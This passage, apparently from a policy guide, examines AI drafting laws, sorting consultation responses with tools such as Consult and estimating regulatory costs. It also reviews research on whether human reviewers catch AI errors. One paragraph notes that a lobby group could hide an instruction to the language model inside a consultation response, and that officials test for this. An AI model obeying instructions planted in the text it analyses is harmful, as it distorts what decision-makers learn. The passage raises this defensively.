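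Other laws may also need consequential changes. A search for references to section 12 finds a penalty for landlords who break "section 12(1)", but the new section has no subsection (1). The tribunal's rules still require tenants to wait 30 days before making a claim. Those rules don't mention section 12, so the lawyer needs a second search for deposits and the 30-day period, which would also find the older deposit statute. Tribunal staff might have mentioned both the rules and the statute if someone had asked them.

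Finally, the ministry never asked for the repeal of section 19, which requires landlords to give a receipt for a deposit. The tool marked the section as redundant because consumer law already requires receipts from traders. But a person who rents out a spare room isn't a trader, so their lodger would lose the right to a receipt. Before accepting a repeal, the lawyer should identify everyone the old rule protects and find the provision that will protect them afterwards. Rangone and Megale give a more serious example, in which a mistaken repeal removes affirmative action provisions and leads to unlawful discrimination.

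After these checks, the amendment might look like this:

> In section 12(1), for "30 days" substitute "14 days".
>
> In rule 8 of the Tribunal Rules, for "30 days" substitute "14 days".
>
> These changes apply to tenancies that end on or after the day this section comes into force.

The first line leaves the exception, the definition, the penalty and the receipt rule unchanged. Asking the tool for the smallest change would have prevented most of the mistakes, but it would not have produced the other two lines, which depend on knowing about the tribunal's rules and considering tenancies that have already ended. The lawyer still has to decide what to do about the older statute.

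### Laws and regulations that AI helped to write

The Porto Alegre ordinance went through much less checking than this. Councillor Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for a proposal to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council approved it in 2023, and only afterwards did he reveal that ChatGPT had written it. The other councillors could read the proposal, but they had no reason to look for the mistakes that language models typically make. Ordinary reading may have been enough for a short rule about one charge.

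In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to suggest and draft changes to the country's laws, with the aim of making lawmaking up to 70% faster. To judge whether the office succeeds, the government would need to track how many suggestions its lawyers reject and how many laws it later has to correct, as well as speed.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to draft federal regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a complete proposal should be ready for White House review within 30 days. That schedule in principle leaves nearly the whole month for checking, but Zerzan also said "We want good enough", and the department had lost more than 100 attorneys since the president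 returned to office.

A reviewer needs to know what an AI-drafted rule should contain, because proofreading might catch a wrong word but not a missing section. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He asked for a topic, and the model produced something that resembled a notice of a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the only part that would be legally binding. Another had the impression that the staff's future job would be to proofread.

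A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished in January. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

### AI that recommends repeals

The most ambitious US plan concerned existing rules. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wanted to use an AI tool to help eliminate about half of 200,000 federal rules by January 2026, according to Marcus's *DOGE plans to use AI to identify 50% of 200,000 federal regulations*. The White House and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) called the work preliminary. HUD had nevertheless used the tool on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, or more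 than 100 each working day, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. One HUD employee said that the tool misread the law and flagged mistakes that the drafters had not made.

According to documents in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, DOGE intended its SweetREX tool to recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers would review the recommendations and agency staff would make the final decision. But the instructions made elimination "the default case", and anyone who disagreed had to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet.

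A person could therefore intervene in every decision, as the expert group's definition of human in the loop requires. But staff had to write reasons only for keeping a rule, not for deleting it. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* describes the recommendations as "presumptively correct". If an official is unsure whether section 19 protects lodgers, the easiest option is to leave the cell blank, and the agency then proposes a repeal that nobody has examined. The agency could reverse the default by asking staff to explain each deletion, including who would lose protection.

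One of FedScoop's sources said that the documents do not show whether HUD rescinded any rule on SweetREX's recommendation. An agency that repeals a rule on an AI tool's recommendation may have to defend the repeal in court. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, said in GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that judges look for a rational connection between the evidence and the decision. An agency will struggle to show that connection if its staff can't reconstruct what the tool did. A contributor to Notice & Comment writes that an agency relying on AI also has to explain and justify that choice.

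### Do later stages catch the mistakes?

A bill passes through government lawyers, ministers, committees and votes, and opposition members have a motive to find faults in it. If three stages each independently missed 30% of mistakes, 2.7% would get through all three. Rangone and Megale accept that procedures with several participants are an important safeguard, but doubt that they can detect and correct the unintended consequences of using AI, because people tend to trust a machine's output and favour what confirms their beliefs. Public bodies also often fail to disclose how they use AI.

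The 2.7% figure assumes that the stages are independent. Suppose the ministry's list of affected laws leaves out the deposit statute, and every later reader works from that list. They may all miss the omission, and the chance that it survives could be close to 30%. Some texts also skip stages. Rangone and Megale note that Italy's parliament often approves amendments collectively, without a compulsory impact assessment.

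South Africa's draft national AI policy shows how an error can get past several officials. The Cabinet approved the draft for public comment, and the government published it on 10 April 2026. The news outlet News24 then discovered that several of the academic journals it cited were fictitious (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The headline of Whitehead (2026), *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography*, attributes the error to a failure to check the references. The new draft may not appear until March 2027.

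This was a policy paper, not a bill, but it is evidence for both sides. Officials and ministers missed one of the easiest mistakes to find, since anyone can look up a journal. Public scrutiny caught it in about two weeks, before the policy took effect. A missing transitional provision would have been much harder for a journalist to notice, because there is no false title to search for.

Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports on US health department notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Of seven articles the notices cited, two appeared to be invented and three others did not exist in the journals named. Judge Christopher Cooper called such citations a hallmark of AI and temporarily blocked the new grant conditions. He examined the notices because several counties and organisations had sued, which many people affected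 by a rule can't afford to do.

People also make drafting mistakes without AI. When the US Congress rewrote its tax law in 2017, both chambers voted for a text that accidentally left interior improvements to commercial buildings out of a list of property that could be written off over 15 years. Shops and restaurants had to spread the cost over 39 years until Congress corrected the omission in March 2020. AI can also help with old mistakes like this. Rangone and Megale mention the Regulatory Clean Up Initiative, a US project that uses language software to find errors in existing rules.

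These cases support Rangone and Megale's doubt, but they can't show how often scrutiny fails, because a mistake that a committee clerk corrects doesn't reach the newspapers. The cases also don't show that AI makes drafting worse. To test whether it does, a ministry could give the same instructions to lawyers with and without the tool, then have other lawyers count the mistakes and omissions in both sets of drafts.

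The ministry can make later checks more independent by sending parliament a record of its own checks with the housing bill. The record would list the clauses AI drafted, the databases and search terms the lawyers used, and the repeals the tool suggested. A committee clerk who sees that nobody searched for "deposit" can run that search and find the missing statute before the vote.

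## What must a person check when AI sorts consultation responses or estimates a law's effects?

Before the housing bill goes to parliament, the ministry asks the public about it and receives 20,000 responses. Most people who object to the 14-day deadline for returning deposits are landlords who want more time to inspect the property. But a women's refuge and a few tenants warn that when a couple rent together and one flees violence, a landlord rushing to meet the deadline may pay the whole deposit to the partner who stayed. If an AI tool files their responses under "deadline too short", ministers may never hear about this problem.

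### From responses to themes

The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read a sample, write a list of themes and then go through the responses one by one, noting which themes each contains. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built a tool called Consult that does much of this with a language model. DSIT describes its steps in a public record:

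| Step | What Consult does | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Groups responses by whether they agree with the proposal, then lists the topics in each batch | Read a random sample of responses before looking at the topics |
| Merge | Combines similar topics into a shorter list with neutral wording | Compare the short list with the long one, and add, split or rename themes |
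| Assign | Matches each response to one theme, several or none, and gives a reason | Read responses and correct their themes |
| Count | Shows how often each theme appears | Look up the responses behind a number and see who sent them |

The most important check is how topics have been merged into themes, because Consult then sorts every response into the themes that officials have approved. Whether two topics belong together depends on what the ministry has to decide, so the software can't settle it. Scottish officials who used Consult, for example, split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into a separate theme for each characteristic. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tried four ways of analysing 63 United Nations texts with AI and found no technical criterion for choosing between them.

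The European Commission's *DORIS+* describes a dashboard that its departments use to analyse answers to public consultations. Rangone and Megale add that the dashboard includes an Amazon component that detects key phrases, sentiment and common topics. In 2024 the Commission told the Ombudsman about a planned in-house tool that would also summarise and translate contributions, which can arrive in any of 24 languages. Staff would compare the contributions the tool selected with the originals, which can reveal a bad translation but not a contribution the tool failed to select. The Commission had no standard process for verifying AI output and left each system's owner to define one.

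### How well Consult agrees with people

Consult's evaluators measure agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer finds themes A, B and C in a response and Consult finds only A and B, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators calculate this for each response and take the average.

| Consultation | Responses left unchanged by reviewers | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1 between reviewers |
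|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, cosmetic procedures | 60% | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier test |
| Independent Water Commission | not given | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| DWP, disability benefits | 73% | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The Scottish figures come from *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), which covers Consult's first live consultation, with more than 2,000 responses. The DWP figures come from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to 17 questions. The Incubator concludes that agreement was higher between Consult and the reviewers than among the reviewers themselves.

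That comparison favours the tool. The reviewers saw Consult's themes and corrected them, so any theme they accepted without much thought counts as agreement. The two DWP scores also come from different phases of the evaluation, between which experts gave feedback on the themes. For the water consultation, the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups 83% of the time. The groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time, but they had one chance to find a match while Consult had two.

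The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) provides stronger evidence about a similar tool, because it includes blind tests in which people chose themes without seeing the tool's answers. The CAT scored 0.75 in the blind tests and 0.93 when reviewers corrected its output. The two scores came from different consultations, so reviewers' tendency to stay close to the first answer they see may explain only part of the gap. The blind tests still support the tool, because on the questions where the department could make the comparison, the CAT agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other (0.56 and 0.52, corrected for chance).

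People also make mistakes that software avoids. In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers skipped responses, put labels in the wrong place or misapplied the method in 29 of 1,200 cases. They still matched a senior adviser's choice of themes 70% to 73% of the time, compared with 62% for Consult.

Consult sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds for each of the 50,000 responses, so the experts can only have checked a sample. The Department for Transport estimates that the CAT saves 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation. But the Scottish reviewers found approving the themes difficult, and no easier by the end, and they worried about mistakes because they could not edit the themes afterwards.

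Reviewers mostly corrected omissions. They added 1,671 themes to the Scottish responses and removed 763. In the main phase of the DWP evaluation, they added 19,047 and removed 6,498. The CAT had the opposite problem in its blind tests. It found 90% of the themes people had assigned but added many they had not. A ministry needs to know whether its own tool tends to miss themes or add too many before it decides what reviewers should look for.

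### How an objection gets lost

Scottish reviewers could label a response "Other" if it raised something missing from the list. They did so 793 times, while Consult used the label 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", so Consult had missed a reason that a person could see. Some of the "Other" labels were reviewers' mistakes. When reviewers looked again, they often found the missing point in Consult's original long list, which suggests that it was lost when the list was shortened.

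In the DWP evaluation, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of answers, or about 3,200. The Incubator for AI takes this as a sign that the list was complete enough. That may be right, but a person has to read those answers to find out whether they are unrelated remarks or include the same objection hundreds of times.

A good average score doesn't rule this out. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 housing responses mention violent partners along with one other point, and the tool catches only the other point. The F1 score for each of those responses falls from 1 to 0.67, but the average for the whole consultation falls by only about 0.003. The DWP evaluation also found that reviewers' corrections moved themes by half a place in the ranking on average. However, it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, which in the housing consultation would exclude anything raised by fewer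 than 1,000 people.

Broad themes can also group together respondents who want different things. Rangone and Megale warn that this can make an opinion look like the majority view when it isn't. If the ministry reports that 6,000 people think the deadline is too short, it may give landlords more time and do nothing for tenants who have fled. Breaking down each theme by type of respondent would show that a refuge is among the 6,000, which should prompt someone to read its response.

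Campaigns create a different problem because they can supply most of the responses. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, 48,345 of them through four campaigns. Two of the campaign surveys asked the Commission's own questions, and it included those answers in its main analysis and noted how much they increased the totals. It reported separately on the other two campaigns, one of which produced 970 responses from a single template. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations individually.

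Keeping campaigns visible in this way is better than counting every copy of a letter as a separate argument or deleting the copies. If the ministry counts 5,000 copies separately, the letter may push everything else down the ranking. If it deletes them, it may also delete a paragraph that one tenant added about her own case. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so the number of responses doesn't measure public opinion. In its internal guidance, the Department for Transport prefers "a dominant view was" to "47% of respondents felt".

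Someone who knows how the tool works can also try to manipulate it. A lobby group could use AI to write 1,000 letters worded differently enough that a search for duplicates would miss them, or hide an instruction to the language model inside a response. The Department for Transport is testing the CAT against hidden instructions. Officials can look for bursts of similar arguments and rerun the analysis without the suspicious responses to see whether the ranking changes.

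Tools may also work less well for some respondents than for others. Rangone (2023), in *Revolutionary Impact in Life-Cycle of Rules*, mentions the exclusion of informal accounts and texts with mistakes. The evidence so far is reassuring but limited. DWP's reviewers chose "None of the above" equally often for disabled and non-disabled respondents. The Department for Transport found no consistent bias in how the CAT assigned themes, but only seven people in its test had no formal qualifications.

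### Sampling what the tool left out

Once the ministry knows about the refuge's objection, it can add the objection as a separate theme and run the assignment again. Suppose the tool then finds 12 responses that raise it. To estimate how many the tool missed, an official draws 300 at random from the nearly 20,000 others and reads them without seeing the tool's labels.

Suppose none of the 300 sampled responses mentions the problem. If a share *p* of the unassigned responses did mention it, the chance of drawing 300 without one would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The ministry can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but among 20,000 responses that could still mean up to about 200 missed objections. If the official finds one response that mentions the problem, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or more than 300 responses.

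The official would have to read nearly 3,000 responses to bring the limit down to 20. Reviewers of the CAT's themes took between one and five hours per 100 responses, so reading that many could take 30 to 150 hours. The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every objection. A reader who overlooks half of them can rule out only a rate above 2%, or 400 responses.

The Department for Transport uses a similar calculation to decide how many responses its staff should read when they review the list of themes. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each present in at least 5% of responses, it recommends starting with 120. That is enough for common themes, but if only 25 of the 5,000 responses raise the same objection, the sample is more likely than not to miss all 25.

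To find an objection that rare, officials should read the responses labelled "No reason given" or "Other", along with submissions from organisations that work with the people affected. They can also search for words such as "violence" and "joint tenancy". The ministry needs only one clear response to learn that the deadline could send money to the wrong person.

These checks will matter more as officials read fewer of the responses themselves. The Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every response, but only once they had more confidence in the tool. In *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, DSIT announced in 2025 that major consultations would soon use Consult without officials reading each response, although officials would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them. According to the Incubator for AI's *Processing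 consultation responses to support policymaking*, Consult is being tested on a small number of live consultations, and a wider rollout should follow in 2027.

### What can a respondent do if the tool left out their view?

Consult has no appeals process because, according to DSIT, it makes no decisions. People who want a review have to go to the department that ran the consultation. The tool still affects what ministers know when they decide, and DSIT mentions legal concerns about making sure that officials properly read and consider all responses.

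The refuge would first have to discover the mistake. The ministry's report will include "deadline too short", and the refuge may assume this covers its point. Redress here would mean correcting the record and having someone consider the objection before the ministry finalises the bill, though the ministry could still reject it.

Publishing the theme assignments would help people discover errors. Each respondent could use a reference number to look up their themes, each theme's definition and the tool's reason for choosing it, which Consult already produces. The refuge would see that the tool had recorded only a complaint about time. Researchers could use the same list to check the totals. The ministry should not publish the full text of every response alongside the list, because a tenant who fled violence may have described where she lives now.

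Publication would lead to corrections only if someone at the ministry reads the complaints, has the power to change the themes and does so while the bill can still change. Governments don't always publish even the responses. When asked about publishing responses to the water consultation, the government said the decision belonged to the Commission, according to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission*. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that people whose views AI summarises should be able to trace the summary back to the evidence and contest it.

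Some tools already let people challenge the AI's interpretation during a meeting. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, which records group discussions and identifies their themes while the participants are still in the room. For a written consultation, the ministry could email respondents the themes assigned to their responses and allow two weeks for corrections. If 2% of the 20,000 respondents replied and each reply took five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 33 hours. People who never open the email would still depend on the ministry's own sampling to catch errors.

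### Estimating what a law will cost

The ministry also uses consultation responses in the regulatory impact assessment, where it estimates the bill's costs and benefits. Rangone and Megale think AI can do some of this work well, including collecting public data and research, finding the existing rules that apply and calculating the burdens of different options.

Germany's Federal Statistical Office is experimenting with machine learning to find the passages in draft laws that change compliance costs, and identify who must pay them and how often. A project in Portugal used deep learning to find duties to provide information and estimate their cost with the standard cost model. That model multiplies the cost of doing a task once by the number of times people must do it each year.

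Suppose the housing bill requires landlords to send an itemised statement whenever they keep part of a deposit. Each statement takes 15 minutes at €32 an hour, so it costs €8. If 400,000 tenancies end each year and landlords keep part of the deposit in a quarter of them, the duty costs €800,000 a year. A tool that misses this condition will count a statement for every tenancy that ends and estimate €3.2 million. If it misses the whole clause, it will leave out the cost of the duty, but the bill's total will still look complete.

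An official can check for the first mistake by comparing the calculation with the clause. The ministry can find out how often a tool overlooks clauses by running it on old bills whose costs officials have already listed in full. Rangone thought in 2023 that automating this work was not useful because people can easily do it. That may be true of one short bill, but it is less true of a country's entire body of law.

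Other parts of an impact assessment have no correct answer to check against. Suppose the ministry is considering a ban on old gas heaters in rented homes, which would cost €30 million and prevent ten deaths a year. If the assessment values a life at €2 million, the benefit is €20 million and the ban looks too expensive. At €4 million, the benefit is €40 million and the ban looks worthwhile. A tool can calculate that the result changes at €3 million, but it can't determine whether a life is worth more than that.

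Rangone and Megale want people to decide how to value human life or air quality and how to weigh advantages against disadvantages. If an official asks a language model for a complete assessment, the assessment may rest on a value that no official chose. Officials should set the value before they run the tool and publish it, along with the point at which a different value would change the result.

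Rangone and Megale also warn that a tool that relies on historical data may underestimate new risks. The 14-day deadline doesn't exist yet, so the ministry has no records of what happens to joint tenants under it. Its best evidence may be the refuge's response, so the officials who estimate the bill's effects need to see that response too.

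## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

A benefits agency that sends flagged claims to caseworkers counts on them to notice when the software is wrong. A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output, missing something the tool never flagged, overriding an output that was right, or overriding more readily for some groups than for others. Researchers have found all four failures, but have also found child welfare staff who corrected many faulty scores.

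### The case against relying on oversight

Laws and guidelines often require a person to oversee a public body's algorithms. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 such documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were enacted or proposed laws, eight gave policy guidance, and ten concerned risk scores used in US criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by what they ask of the human:

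| Approach | Documents | Example | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | The EU's data protection regulation | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything |
| Stress the official's discretion | 14 | Canada's directive, under which a human makes the final decision in high-impact cases | People tend to override algorithms for the worse |
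| Require "meaningful" oversight | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | The documents don't define "meaningful", and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

The third group includes the Ethics Guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI.

One of Green's two main criticisms is that most research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches, that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. People often trust poor recommendations and discount good ones, even when they are free to override the tool and have been told to verify it. Part of the difficulty is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to judge its predictions.

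The other criticism is that mandatory oversight makes a bad tool look safe and moves the blame to whoever operates it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Courts have relied on oversight in a similar way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some.

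He wants agencies to justify a tool in writing before using it, not to remove the human and let the algorithm decide. An agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the tool is, then ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the work. In the mixed cases, people should decide unless rigorous tests show that the tool helps them.

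The agency would also need evidence that its staff can oversee the tool. Developers could test human oversight in experiments with members of the public first, because this is quick, and then with the officials who will do the job. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which requires a city council vote. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the tool.

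The criticism about blame holds even if reviewers are excellent, since careful review can't justify a tool that nobody should be using. The criticism about performance depends on the experiments, which cover very different tasks, and doesn't affect arguments for a human decision that don't depend on accuracy, such as a claimant's interest in being heard.

### Accepting a wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine failed to flag. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong advice from a chatbot affects people who help others apply for food benefits. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and gave each 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical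 appointment.

A control group of 31 caseworkers answered the questions alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45. The control group got 49% of the questions right, and the caseworkers with suggestions averaged 70%.

The chatbot therefore helped overall, but the average conceals what happened when it was wrong. For 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, the shares of correct answers were:

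| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Three in four caseworkers answered an easy question correctly on their own, but only three in ten did when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer.

Based on these figures, a chatbot would improve the average on hard questions if it were right only 17% of the time, because the caseworkers knew so little, but on easy questions it would have to be right about 81% of the time. The calculation assumes that caseworkers follow good and bad chatbots equally readily, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference. The caseworkers' impressions of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). An organisation that introduces a chatbot for unusual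 cases could therefore make its routine advice worse without its staff noticing.

If wrong flags affected officials in the imagined benefits agency just as badly, halving their accuracy, the officials would release only about 22,000 of the 49,500 correct claims that the tool flags, instead of 44,550. Some 27,000 families would still be waiting after an official had reviewed their file. The review would still be worth having, because without it all 49,500 would wait.

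Police officers in London also trusted a live facial recognition system too much. Green cites research in which officers judged its matches to be correct at three times the real rate. Their task included overseeing the system, and nobody had ordered them to follow it.

### Missing what the tool did not flag

Every question in the Los Angeles experiment came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show what people overlook when a tool gives no warning. Green cites older research on automation in which people failed to act because no alert appeared. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are. In a benefits agency, even excellent caseworkers can't correct a missed claim that never reaches them.

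Reviewers have a better chance of catching errors when they can see the original material. The Scottish officials who checked Consult's output could read each consultation response beside the themes, and they added more than twice as many themes as they removed.

A tool can also help people notice things. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official sends them follow-up questions. If the official leaves out an important topic, such as whether the worker had complained about safety, they may decide the claim wrongly or need another round of letters.

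The officials drafted questions for a sample of 200 past cases in which the worker had quit. In alternate weeks, a language model suggested topics and drafted questions for the officials to edit. The trial produced 788 drafts. Members of the agency's quality team then compared pairs of drafts for the same case without knowing which the model had helped write.

With the model, officials asked an average of 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, and four of the eight said that it sometimes or often found topics they might have missed. But the quality team had no clear preference for the drafts written with the model's help. Only the two officials who said that the model *often* found such topics improved. The quality team strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the model, and the gap between them and their colleagues disappeared.

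Two officials are too few to generalize from, but the result makes sense because a list of topics is most useful to someone who would otherwise forget them. The result doesn't rule out automation bias, because a draft can be better overall and still lack a topic that the official would have thought of without the model's list.

### Overriding a correct output

People also reject good advice. When the chatbots in Los Angeles were right at least 96% of the time, caseworkers answered only 76% of the questions correctly. On hard questions, they answered 65% correctly with a chatbot that was never wrong. Gosciak and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of trust. The caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones, so they accepted some bad ones and rejected some good ones.

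*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found even more reluctance. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one in each pair to hire or lend to.

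The applicants were real people who had already added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers paid the human resources professionals according to one chosen applicant's sums and the bankers according to one chosen applicant's repayment, so both groups had a financial incentive to choose well. About a third of the professionals chose alone, and the others had advice from one of two AI models. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" model used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

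Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either model every time, but they seldom deferred to the models. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The professionals with AI advice earned no more than those without it.

Judges also often depart from algorithms' recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, mentions an experiment in which judges followed the recommendations of a pretrial risk score 70% of the time. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them.

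These overrides are harder to call mistakes, because the judge must still decide how much risk justifies locking someone up. A judge may also have information that the algorithm lacks. One study in *Man and machine* found that some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. A model trained with additional information predicted these judges' decisions better and the weaker judges' decisions worse. This suggests the successful judges made good use of facts that the others ignored or misread.

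### Overriding unevenly across groups

The Joint Research Centre's experiment was mainly about discrimination. When choosing alone, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues warned participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but participants were still as likely to follow it as the fair model. They followed neither very closely, but the biased advice influenced enough choices to reverse the result for women. In its summary of the research for the Commission, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

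Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, but their data support a weaker claim. Professionals who had said they preferred men or Germans did choose them more often, but the effect was equally strong with the fair model, the generic model and no AI, so the advice neither amplified nor restrained these preferences. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants discussed where the biases came from. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, which is a reason to doubt that individual reviewers will correct a bias their organisation has accepted.

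Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In experiments in the Netherlands, they gave participants a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whichever source they believed it came from.

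Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no selective adherence. They suggest the officials had become more alert to discrimination after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. If that explanation is right, reviewers can resist a stereotype when a recent event has made them alert to discrimination. The experiment can't show how long the effect lasts.

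Evidence from American courts is less encouraging. Green cites studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. *Man and machine* reports that a defendant's race, age, employment and marital status predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice in sentencing. Some of these differences may reflect facts about the cases that the score left out, but an agency that records only its overall override rate would not notice any of them.

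### The hotline staff who corrected faulty scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline see the score when they decide whether to investigate a report. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones that staff had seen.

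Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Green, who is sceptical of oversight in general, accepts that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

The conditions were favourable for catching errors. Staff handled every report, including those the model scored too low. They had also heard the caller's account, which the model did not use. If a caller described serious injuries and the screen showed a low score, something was clearly wrong.

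The comparison is also limited as evidence about redress by design, because De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the displayed scores against the scores a working tool would have given. Staff who ignored a faulty score may only have moved closer to the tool's intended answer, which could itself have been wrong for the family. The hotline shows that experienced staff can notice a malfunction. It is weaker evidence that they would notice a wrong decision by a system working as designed, because such a decision may look reasonable.

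### Why the results differ

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was more accurate.

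Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and today's models are far more capable, so the averages are out of date. The pattern is still useful, because a person who is usually right has a better basis for deciding when to disagree. It also fits the later experiments:

| Reviewers | More accurate alone | Extra information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles caseworkers | The chatbot, in nearly every version | None, because the researchers asked them not to look anything up | Accepted many wrong suggestions and rejected many correct ones |
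| Italian and German professionals | The AI, for most participants | None, because they saw the same kinds of facts as the generic model | Often ignored good advice but absorbed some of the bias |
| US judges | Varies by judge | The hearing and the case file | Some beat the algorithm, and overrides differed by race |
| Allegheny hotline staff | Not measured | The caller's account and the family's records | Corrected many faulty scores |

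Without new facts, a reviewer can only weigh the same evidence again, and the tool may be better at that. This supports the earlier argument for telephoning the claimant. But extra information doesn't guarantee a better decision, as the judges show. It helps only if it is relevant and the reviewer gives it the right weight.

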